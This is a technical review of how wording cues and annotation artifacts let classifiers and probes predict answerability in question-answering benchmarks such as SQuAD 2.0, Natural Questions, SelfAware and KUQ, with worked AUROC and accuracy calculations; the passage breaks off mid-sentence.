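# Surface cues in benchmarks of unanswerable and false-premise questions

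## Unanswerable questions, false premises and surface cues

Language models often answer questions that have no answer. To measure how often they notice, researchers build benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. A model does well if it answers the answerable ones and abstains on the rest, either by declining to answer or by saying that the question cannot be answered. People often take a high score as evidence that the model knows the limits of its knowledge, which is safe only if the wording of the questions doesn't reveal which ones are answerable.

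Some unanswerable questions can be recognized from their wording alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" A reader can label it without knowing anything about transport, because "will" and a distant date are enough, and a program that only counts words could do the same. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022), a paper on questions put to databases of facts, includes an example whose wording gives no such clue, "C. Manning works at which European University?" Christopher Manning, a computer scientist, worked at Stanford in California when the paper came out, and whoever labels the question has to know that or look it up. If the question named an Oxford professor instead, it would be answerable.

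### Four grounds for not answering

Benchmarks treat a question as one the model should not answer on quite different grounds.

In reading tests, the model must answer from a given passage alone, and sometimes the passage lacks the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, in which one passage on wildlife law comes with the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage mentions the treaty, which banned the hunting of right and gray whales, but never names it. The question therefore counts as unanswerable, even though plenty of people may know the name.

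Some questions are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer. Astronomers do not know whether humans will ever find alien life, and no amount of extra training data would enable a chatbot to answer that question.

Sometimes a question's premise is false, as with Manning's European university. A good response corrects the premise, which requires the relevant fact. A model with no information about Manning would be in a worse position to abstain than one with extensive information about him.

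Sometimes the question is sound but a particular model does not know the answer. For example, a large model may store the birthplace of a minor botanist when a small one does not. Only this case is a knowledge gap in the model. The label depends on the model as much as on the question, so it can change with every new release.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make this criticism of SelfAware, the benchmark of Yin and colleagues, in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable whether the respondent is a model with one billion parameters, a model with 70 billion or a human being, and regardless of how much the respondent knows about mountains. In Seo and colleagues' terms, the label rests on question-side information and includes no model-side information.

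The four grounds are a simplification. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) sort 20 datasets into six scenarios, which they say can overlap and don't cover every case. Three match grounds above: unknown answers, false premises and contexts that lack a key detail. Matters of taste and unclear requests are better described as defects of the question. Stale questions, which are about events after a model's training, are closest to a knowledge gap because their label depends on when the training data ends.

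*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required each model to answer a question, declare it defective, or declare it sound but beyond the model's own ability. A question counted as beyond a model only if that model had failed it. Performance was measured by F1, which balances misses against false alarms and here runs from 0 to 100. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at spotting defective questions and 29.0 at admitting its own gaps. On mathematics the order reversed, with scores of 57.6 and 70.7. A good score on one task is therefore little evidence of a good score on the other. The defective knowledge questions all came from SelfAware and the sound ones from two other datasets, so the model may have earned some of its 72.0 by recognising the style of SelfAware's questions rather than their defects.

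### How a cue gets into a dataset

A surface cue is a feature of a question's wording, style or topic that predicts its label without any check of knowledge or evidence. Some cues also hold outside benchmarks. For example, people who ask about 2050 are usually asking something nobody can know. An artifact is a surface cue that comes from how the dataset was built, and it may not hold elsewhere.

The easiest way to create a surface cue is to collect answerable and unanswerable questions from separate sources. Yin and colleagues took unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and answerable ones from existing question-answering datasets, so a model can label a question unanswerable because it is written like a web forum post.

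Automatic edits leave more regular cues. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question, so the unanswerable version is always shorter. Automatically pairing questions with passages can create a different cue. Rajpurkar and colleagues point to an earlier dataset in which 65% of the unanswerable items had no plausible answer in the passage. For instance, a question might ask for a company when the passage mentions none. A system could reject those items by checking whether the passage contains the right type of answer, without understanding what it says.

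Writers' habits can also give away the answer, though less visibly. The best-known case comes from a related task, natural language inference, in which a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For SNLI, the first large English dataset of this kind, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The workers had fallen into routines. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the people in it were asleep. For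 neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose, a habit they may have picked up from the instructions, whose sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tested models given only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six, the models did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar cues to the label in hypotheses written by language models.

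### Text-only baselines, probes and AUROC

These researchers trained a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the text and has no access to the model under test. In a reading benchmark, it is usually a question-only classifier, which gets the question without the passage. Many baselines are even simpler, such as a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words that occur and ignores their order. TF-IDF is a variant that gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. The researcher trains the classifier on some of the labelled questions and scores it on others. The score describes the dataset and does not depend on which language model is tested afterwards.

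As a language model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that instead takes these activations as input and learns to predict a property from them, in this case whether the question is answerable.

Researchers commonly score both tools by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Classification*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

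The sum is easy to do by hand with two unanswerable questions as the positives, two answerable ones as the negatives, and a crude classifier that adds one point for the word "will" and one for a future date.

| Question | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050? | Unanswerable | 2 |
| C. Manning works at which European University? | Unanswerable | 0 |
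| Will ice float on water? | Answerable | 1 |
| Which river runs through Vienna? | Answerable | 0 |

Two positives and two negatives make four pairs. The transport question scores higher than both answerable questions, which adds two points. The Manning question scores lower than the ice question, which adds nothing, and ties with the Vienna question, which adds half a point. The total is 2.5 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.625. The rule detects the transport question from its style but can't detect the Manning question, because that requires knowing a fact.

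When one class is more common than the other, accuracy can mislead in ways that AUROC does not. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, rest on a false premise. A classifier that labeled every question as having no false premise would be right about 75% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because all its scores would tie.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested probes and a bag-of-words classifier on the same questions. On SelfAware, probes on five models reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, while the bag-of-words classifier reached 0.87 from the question text. Activations also encode the words of the question, so a probe can pick up the same style, and its high score is not clear evidence that the model has an internal sense of what has no answer. On CREPE, where both classes come from one forum, the bag of words reached 0.59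 and the probes 0.69 to 0.73. Even this gap can't all be credited to the model's knowledge, because a bag of words ignores word order and a better text classifier might close part of it.

### Available, used, necessary

A strong text-only baseline shows that a cue is available. Two other kinds of experiment are needed, one to show that a particular system uses the cue and another to show that the system's performance would disappear without it.

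The text-only baseline is the right test of whether a cue is available. A high score proves that a cue exists, but the dataset may still contain cues if the score is low. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that adding a single word of the premise was enough to solve 15% of the SNLI items that hypothesis-only classifiers had got wrong. The type mismatch between question and passage is a cue of this sort, because a classifier can detect it only when it has both.

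To find out whether a system uses a cue, an experimenter has to change the input and observe the output. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, kept the hypothesis fixed and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this by putting her in a green field, and the rewritten premise implies it by putting her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara. Any cue in the hypothesis to the original label now points to the wrong one. A model trained on ordinary SNLI, which contains such cues, still got at least 76% right for five of the six possible label changes. It got only 42% right for the sixth, from neutral to implied, so the cues still had some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that when a partial-input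 baseline is strong, the full model might be ignoring the premise and needs to be checked.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a rougher version. They replaced each item's premise or passage with one from another item chosen at random and counted how often the prediction changed. Models trained on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, changed their predictions between 47% and 82% of the time, so they often ignored the premise. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed theirs at least 97% of the time, although its questions also carry cues. This is good evidence that the models attend to the passage, but weaker evidence that they understand it, because a random passage shares few words with the question and, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a system that only matches words could pass.

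Probes raise the same issue inside the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether the model uses the information a probe finds, and criticises early work for assuming that it does. Wagner's results give a reason to ask, since activations separated SelfAware's two classes almost perfectly, while classifiers trained on the models' confidence in their own answers reached only 0.54 to 0.67. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing this directly by removing the information from the activations and seeing whether the output changes. The reverse operation, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the activations from one input into the processing of another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Neither operation identifies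 what the information is. If a probe has learned to detect the style of a Quora question, erasing what it found will show only whether the model relies on that style.

Testing the claim that performance disappears without the cue requires a test set that lacks the cue. Gururangan and colleagues approximated one by keeping only the SNLI items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The accuracy of the best of three inference models fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. They took the drop as a sign that such models rely heavily on artifacts, which is plausible, but 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would give on three labels, so the cue cannot explain all of the performance. The filtered set also still contained cues because, as they note, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a clue to the other two labels.

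Moving to a different dataset can change the kind of question being tested. Wagner's probes lost more than 0.2 AUROC between SelfAware and CREPE, probably in large part because CREPE's questions share a source. But the questions also changed from things nobody can know to false premises, which may be harder to detect. A cleaner experiment uses minimal pairs, in which an answerable and an unanswerable question differ only in the detail that changes the label, as in the question about Manning and its twin about a professor at Oxford.

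## SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions: questions a passage does not answer

In SQuAD 1.1, a system read a Wikipedia paragraph and marked the words that answered a question. Every question had an answer in the paragraph, so the system could pick the words that looked most closely related to the question without checking that they answered it. In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs, so that this strategy would often give a wrong answer.

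### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

The new questions had to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a system could reject any question that shared few words with it. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for, so that a system could not identify unanswerable questions just by checking whether that type was present.

Crowdworkers received a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that were impossible to answer from that paragraph alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed them the existing SQuAD 1.1 questions so that the new ones would look similar, asked them to spend seven minutes on each paragraph and paid them $10.50 an hour. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, since people who misunderstood the task tended to quit early. A third of the questions in the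 SQuAD 2.0 training set are unanswerable. The share is half in the development set, which researchers use for testing because the official test set is hidden.

When a system or a person gave an answer to an unanswerable question, that answer exactly matched the crowdworker's decoy answer about half the time.

Rajpurkar and colleagues then read 100 of the unanswerable questions in the development set and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

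| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Hospital pharmacies decided to outsource risky preparations. Which functions have they never outsourced? | 9% |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread. Whose extinction made rainforests decline? | 20% |
| Entity swap | The passage gives a sea-level projection from a third report. What did the fourth report project? | 21% |
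| Mutual exclusion | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers. What did it give away unconditionally? | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville and later came back. After which battle did they leave for good? | 4% |
| Other neutral | Scientists identified the bacterium behind the Black Death. Who discovered that bacterium? | 24% |
| Answerable after all | (labelling errors) | 7% |

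Most of these questions look ordinary. Someone could ask what the fourth report projected, and a different passage would answer it. Negation is the most likely to be noticeable, because it often adds a word such as "never" to the question.

Before SQuAD 2.0, researchers mostly generated unanswerable questions automatically. One method pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article that shares some of its vocabulary. Another edits the question, swapping names and numbers for similar ones and some words for their antonyms. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three systems on each kind, keeping the articles and answerable questions the same. They measured performance by F1, which scores how closely the words of a system's answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns zero.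 The best system scored 83.0 with the re-paired questions, 89.6 with the edited ones and 67.6 with questions written by people. Human readers scored 89.0.

So the crowdworkers' questions were much harder for the systems of 2018. This is only weak evidence that the questions were free of cues, because a better system might detect cues that those three missed. By the time Sen and Saffari (2020) wrote *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, better models had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0.

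### "Never" and "n't"

Sen and Saffari used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that most reading systems used at the time. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) separately on SQuAD 2.0 and four other datasets.

In SQuAD 2.0's training set, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, compared with 33% of all training questions. In the other four datasets, neither figure exceeds 48%. The cue is probably an artifact of how the questions were written, since crowdworkers can make an unanswerable question by negating an answerable one, whereas people who want to know something seldom ask negative questions.

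Sen and Saffari tested how the models handled negation by negating every question in the development sets. "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader", but the answer key still had Rollo. A low score is good here because it means the model has stopped giving the old answer. The score of the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 75.6 to 2.0. The score of the model trained on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, fell only from 73.5 to 68.9, so that model largely ignored the negation.

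The scores of 75.6 and 2.0 almost certainly cover different sets of questions. Half of the development set is unanswerable, so if those questions counted, a model that abstained on every negated question would still score about 50. A score of 2.0 makes sense only if it covers just the answerable half. Sen and Saffari report a normal score of 78.5 on that half in another experiment, which is a fairer baseline than 75.6.

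It is also unclear what the model should have done. Under the annotation rules in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023), anything that isn't X counts as an answer to "What isn't X?", as long as the paragraph contains a sensible candidate. By that rule, a passage that names several people answers "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and a model that abstains is wrong, though less obviously so than one that says Rollo.

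Sen and Saffari attribute the SQuAD 2.0 model's result to the artifact. They may be right, since the models that had not seen such a lopsided use of "n't" mostly kept giving their original answers. But SQuAD 2.0 also contains many examples in which a negation changes the right response, and a model could learn from those what negation does. This test cannot distinguish a model that understands "n't" from one that abstains whenever "n't" appears. Testing on the answerable questions that already contain "n't" or "never" would distinguish them, because a model that relies on the cue should wrongly abstain on those questions.

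### How far a strong cue can lift a score

Even when a cue is right 87% of the time, how much it explains depends mostly on how many questions contain it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Suppose also that the cue appears in 9% of the unanswerable ones, the share for negation in the table above, and that 87% of the questions with the cue are unanswerable, midway between the figures for "n't" and "never". The cue then appears in 45 unanswerable questions and about 7 answerable ones. A classifier that labels those 52 questions unanswerable and the rest answerable gets 45 + 493 = 538 right, or 53.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

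If c is the share of unanswerable questions with the cue and p is how often the cue is right, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (c/2) × (2p − 1)/p

With a perfect cue, p is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/2 + c/2. Even if the word "never" predicted the label perfectly, it would raise accuracy only to 54.5%.

The calculation assumes that the classes are balanced and that the classifier has no other information. Its inputs are also rough, though this doesn't change the result much. The 9% comes from a sample of 100 and includes questions from which the writer removed a negation word, which contain no cue. The 87% comes from the training set, where answerable questions outnumber unanswerable ones two to one. Halving the number of answerable questions to balance the classes would make the cue right about 93% of the time and bring the accuracy to 54.2%.

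### What the question reveals without the passage

A trained classifier can use negation and other cues at once. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained BERT to predict from the question alone whether a SQuAD 2.0 question was answerable. It was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for guessing. By the calculation above, negation can account for about 4 of those 13 points, so the questions must contain other cues.

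Retro-Reader, one of the best systems of the time, also had the passage and got 94.1% right. The question-only classifier therefore achieved less than half of Retro-Reader's improvement over guessing. Its 63.0% is best treated as a minimum for what can be predicted from the question alone, since Asai and Choi chose the classifier's settings on Natural Questions and reused them for SQuAD 2.0. Still, a better question-only classifier would have to score another 31 points higher to match Retro-Reader.

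A second classification of the questions suggests where the remaining cues might be. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, read 230 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 73 from QuAC, a set of dialogues in which one person asks about an article they cannot see.

| Type | What is wrong | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | Names thrown together without sense, or made up | 21.3% | 5.5% |
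| False premise | The question asserts something the passage contradicts | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Topic error | The passage mentions the subject but is about something else | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Missing information | The passage could well have had the answer but doesn't | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Content negation | The question asks for the opposite of what the passage gives | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Answerable after all | (labelling errors) | 10.9% | 6.8% |

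A reader who knows the subject can identify an entity salad from the question alone, because no passage answers it. One example asks what would imply that a certain problem is "NQ-complete", which appears to be an invented variation on NP-complete, a class of problems in computer science. Content negation often leaves a "didn't" in the question. The two types make up about 37% of the unanswerable questions, and a classifier that caught all of them without a false alarm would reach 68.7% by the formula above, which is higher than BERT's 63.0%. Catching negation alone would not reach BERT's score, since even Yatskar's larger share for negation gives only 56.8%.

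The people who wrote QuAC's questions could not see the article, so their unanswerable questions are mostly reasonable ones that it happens not to cover. Yatskar points out that some SQuAD 2.0 questions, by contrast, are unlikely to occur to anyone who has not studied the passage. A system that is good at catching the confusion in such questions may be less good at noticing that a sensible question has no answer in the passage.

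How many of the questions have a false premise depends on how the term is defined. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, treats every type in Rajpurkar and colleagues' list, except labelling errors, as a form of invalid premise. That seems too broad. For example, asking who discovered the plague bacterium assumes that somebody did, which is true, and the question is unanswerable only because the passage leaves out the name.

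### Natural Questions and TyDi QA

If crowdworkers' habits create cues, one remedy is to collect questions from people who want to know the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses real Google searches of at least eight words. Each is paired with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and an annotator looks for a paragraph or table on the page that answers it. About half the time there isn't one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued that this is a harder test than SQuAD 2.0, because spotting questions written to be unanswerable takes little reasoning. TyDi QA similarly collects questions in 11 languages from native speakers who did not know the answers.

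Asai and Choi ran the same comparison on all three datasets. The figures are the percentages of questions each method correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable.

| Dataset | Most common label | Question alone | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |

The question alone gives higher accuracy on the two natural datasets, Natural Questions and TyDi QA, than on SQuAD 2.0. This is partly because their classes are unevenly split, which makes guessing more successful. The gains over guessing are nearly the same, at 13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0, 13.8 on Natural Questions and 12.0 on TyDi QA, so the cues are about as strong in real questions as in SQuAD 2.0.

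The datasets differ far more in how much the text adds. Reading the passage adds 31.1 points beyond the question alone on SQuAD 2.0, while reading the page adds 9.8 on Natural Questions and 9.2 on TyDi QA. The question alone thus achieves 29% of the full system's gain over guessing on SQuAD 2.0, 58% on Natural Questions and 57% on TyDi QA. A good answerability score is therefore weaker evidence that a system checked the text on Natural Questions and TyDi QA than on SQuAD 2.0.

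Part of the reason is that checking the text is harder in Natural Questions. A SQuAD 2.0 question comes with a single paragraph, while a Natural Questions page averages 131 paragraphs. The labels are also less certain. Two annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether a Natural Questions item was answerable, so a system at 82.5% has little room left to improve.

Some labels in Natural Questions also depend only on the question's wording. Annotators first decide whether a question is good or bad, before they see the Wikipedia page. Bad questions include those that are ambiguous or incomprehensible, ask for an opinion, or rest on a clearly false presupposition. Annotators look for an answer only if the question is good. A classifier that sees only the question therefore has the same information that annotators had when they labeled a question bad.

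Asai and Choi read 450 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and judged 38% of them invalid as questions. One is "the judds love can build a bridge album", which seems to come from someone looking for a record by a country duo. On such items, the question-only classifier was wrong 8.5% of the time and the system that also used the page was wrong 7.2% of the time, so the page hardly helped. The page helped more when the question was a sound factual one and the search had supplied a page without the answer. On those items, the question-only classifier was wrong 33.9% of the time and the system that also used the page was wrong 24.1% of the time.

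Other questions are sound but don't suit the format, which requires the answer to be in one paragraph or table. Someone who asks for the "top 10 air defense systems in the world" probably needs several sources and a judgement about what counts as best. Asai and Choi looked at 50 questions that both the question-only classifier and the full system had sorted correctly. Of these, 14% required this kind of listing or ranking, and 32% were too vague or not really questions. Another 13% contained a phrase that suggested they were unanswerable, such as "which of the following" with no options following.

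Some of these cues are not artifacts. A garbled search is hard to answer in any setting, so it is useful for a search engine to recognize one. The single-paragraph rule, however, is specific to the benchmark. A chatbot that can combine several pages may be right to answer the question about air defense, but a system that did so in Natural Questions would lose marks.

Vague wording explains much less in TyDi QA. In the five languages that Asai and Choi examined, 2% to 14% of the unanswerable items were invalid questions, and 50% to 74% were factual questions paired with the wrong Wikipedia page. The question-only classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time on both types, so it was not mainly detecting bad wording. It may have picked up on topic. For example, one Telugu question is about the main crop of a particular Indian village, which a reader could guess Wikipedia is unlikely to cover.

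### Cues in the passage

Cues can also lie in the passage, or in how it matches the question. Asai and Choi withheld the passage, whereas Sen and Saffari deleted the question and found that BERT still scored 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0, 65% of its normal 75.6. This is no evidence that BERT could do the task without the question. Of the 11,873 development questions, 5,945 are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 50.1, and 49.5 is what one would expect from a model that nearly always abstains when it has no question. With only the first word of the question, BERT scored lower, at 22.8, mainly because it got fewer of the unanswerable items right.

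For each question, Sen and Saffari measured the share of its words that also appear in the passage, and counted how many of their five models got it right. When the overlap was high, more models got answerable questions right and fewer got unanswerable ones right. This suggests that the models treated overlap as a sign that the passage had an answer. Relying on this surface cue lowers scores on SQuAD 2.0, because its unanswerable questions had to mention things in the passage. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and unanswerable questions that stay close to the passage may be harder for other reasons.

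In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) took answerable questions and added one sentence to each passage. The sentence repeated most of the question but put "not" before an adjective. For example, one question was which choice people usually leave independent when they want to keep a discussion abstract, and the answer in the passage is "encoding". The added sentence mentions a "base64 choice" that is "not independent", which doesn't change the answer.

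The F1 of three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points, even though all the questions remained answerable. Depending on the model, 38% to 45% of the questions went from a correct answer to "unanswerable", and another 18% to 23% went from a correct answer to a wrong one. Tran and colleagues suspect that the models pick out the sentence that most resembles the question and base their output on that sentence alone. This fits well with an earlier result from Sen and Saffari, whose SQuAD 2.0 model lost only about 5 points when they shuffled the sentences of each passage.

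This is much better evidence that models use a cue than the negated questions provide, because the models changed their answers even though the right answer stayed the same. It does not show how much of the ordinary score depends on the cue, since ordinary passages don't contain such a planted sentence.

Training on SQuAD 2.0 also had a benefit. Tran and colleagues tested models with a more common kind of distracting sentence, one that suggests a wrong answer, and did not let them abstain. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost between 15.5 and 18.9 points, while models trained on SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions, lost between 21.0 and 24.6. Training on unanswerable questions had apparently made models better at telling a real answer from a decoy, though they abstained too readily when allowed to.

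Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, found a larger benefit from training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. They first trained T5, another Google language model, on answerable items from Natural Questions and on questions paired with random passages, which it had to call unanswerable. The model abstained on 98.0% of new random pairs, but on only 1.1% of questions paired with passages that ChatGPT had written to discuss the subject without giving the answer. It had learned little more than to notice when a passage was off the subject. Adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training raised the second rate to 99.9%.

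The test questions all came from the answerable part of Natural Questions, so nothing in their wording marked them as unanswerable. The model must therefore have learned something from SQuAD 2.0 about passages, beyond associating the word "never" with unanswerable questions. It is harder to tell how much it learned, because these rates count only pairs without an answer, and a model that abstained too often would also do well on them.

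### From fine-tuned readers to probes

Researchers usually trained BERT and T5 on tens of thousands of labelled questions and tested them on more of the same kind. Both the models and this method are now dated. A current chatbot normally gets the passage and the question in a prompt, so it has less opportunity to learn that questions containing "never" tend to be unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0, although its training data may include that dataset.

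The datasets are still in use. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tests its method on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and other datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The method looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Such a direction, like a probe, may reflect cues in the labelled questions rather than answerability.

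Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, checked for surface cues with a TF-IDF classifier. They trained probes on six current open-weight models, using 600 SQuAD 2.0 items, half of them unanswerable. Across their reading and mathematics datasets, the probes beat TF-IDF by 0.44 to 0.72 AUROC. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, TF-IDF scored at most 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, which is close to chance. The same kind of classifier reached 0.94 on SelfAware.

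That result is compatible with the 63.0% that Asai and Choi got from the question alone, because the two classifiers are very different. TF-IDF had about 480 items to learn from in each round, while BERT had some 130,000. BERT also takes account of word order, which TF-IDF does not, and had already learned a great deal of English before it was trained on SQuAD. If 9% of unanswerable questions involve negation, TF-IDF would have seen only about 22 examples. Even if it had learned that cue perfectly, the cue would have given an AUROC of only 0.54, because AUROC equals accuracy for a single yes-or-no cue with balanced classes. A low TF-IDF score on SQuAD 2.0 therefore rules out a cue as easy to detect as SelfAware's, but not the weaker cues that BERT found.

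Testing the probes on another dataset gives better evidence about them. Kamiński and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on SQuAD 2.0 to pairs from MuSiQue in which the same question appears once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that doesn't. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90. The wording of the question can't explain that result, but a cue in the passages might.

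## SelfAware and KUQ: questions nobody can answer

An unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question becomes answerable when it is paired with a passage that contains the answer. Yin and colleagues built SelfAware in 2023 to test whether models recognize questions that no passage could answer. The model sees only the question, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Where the questions came from

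Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators judged each question separately, using search engines, and the dataset includes only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. The researchers then read 100 of these to see why they had no answer. Of those, 27% asked about personal preferences, such as whether the reader would rather visit space or the deep sea. Another 25% were about unsettled science, 23% were philosophical and 15% asked about the future. The remaining 10% were mathematical problems that give too little information to solve, such as one that asks how long John's money will last if he spends "3 or 5 dollar a week".

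The 2,337 answerable questions came from three existing datasets: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA, and 182 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

To score a model, Yin and colleagues compared its responses with a list of sentences that express uncertainty, and counted a close match as an abstention. They calculated F1 with the unanswerable questions as the positives, so failing to abstain on an unanswerable question and abstaining on an answerable one both lower the score. GPT-4 scored 75.5 on a sample of 100 questions. Two volunteers averaged 84.9, also on 100 questions.

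*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger dataset called KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions). Crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions rather than taking them from web posts. They received a category with an explanation and examples, wrote a question that fitted it, and said why nobody could answer it. Three workers then checked the category by majority vote. This process produced 3,437 questions in six categories.

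| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? | 19.2% |
| Unsolved problem | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | 12.7% |
| Controversial | How do you describe happiness? | 19.7% |
| False assumption | Why is grass purple? | 15.1% |
| Counterfactual | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? | 16.5% |
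| Ambiguous | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | 16.8% |

Amayuelas and colleagues took the answerable half from the same three datasets that Yin and colleagues used: 1,928 questions from SQuAD, 854 from TriviaQA and 665 from HotpotQA.

### What similarity matching leaves behind

Both teams used a program called SimCSE to choose their answerable questions. SimCSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The teams searched the three datasets for the questions whose lists were closest to those of the unanswerable questions. This is a sensible way to control for topic, because otherwise a classifier might learn that questions about the universe are unanswerable and questions about kings are answerable.

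But the search can only return what the datasets contain, which is almost entirely questions with short factual answers, so the matched questions are closer in topic but still different in kind. The closest match to a question about the fastest transport in 2050 might be one about the top speed of a particular train, which has no "will" or future date in it and asks for a number that somebody has measured. For "How do you describe happiness?" the search might find a question about a philosopher who wrote on happiness. It won't find another question that asks for an opinion, because people who write trivia questions don't ask for opinions.

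KUQ's instructions probably made the difference more regular, as SNLI's may have done. Counterfactual questions are hard to write without "would" or "if", and the example that workers saw for the future category began with "What will be".

SelfAware could have used a better comparison group. Yin and colleagues discarded 1,826 candidate questions because the annotators did not all call them unanswerable. Some of those presumably had answers, and they came from the same websites as the unanswerable questions they kept. Answerable Quora questions would have been much harder to distinguish from the unanswerable ones than SQuAD questions are.

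### How much the words give away

Wagner's bag-of words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware, while the TF-IDF classifier of Kamiński and colleagues reached 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. The higher SelfAware score may just reflect more data, since Kamiński and colleagues used 600 questions and Wagner used 300. Their KUQ score covers only four of the six categories, because they left out false assumptions and ambiguous questions. It therefore doesn't measure whether word counts would catch "Why is grass purple?", which looks much more like an ordinary factual question.

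The TF-IDF classifier has no knowledge of the questions' subjects, yet it also works across datasets. When Kamiński and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91. They had removed duplicates, so repeated questions don't explain the result. Hardly any of the cue is therefore peculiar to Quora users or Mechanical Turk workers. This is as expected for the answerable questions, which both datasets draw from the same three sources. As for the unanswerable ones, people who ask about the future or the meaning of life use much the same words wherever they write.

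This matters for how to read any result that holds on both datasets. Suppose a probe trained on SelfAware also works on KUQ. It is tempting to count this as independent confirmation that the probe detects unanswerability. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, though, the new result should change the odds between two explanations only by

P(success on KUQ | the probe detects unanswerability) / P(success on KUQ | the probe detects genre)

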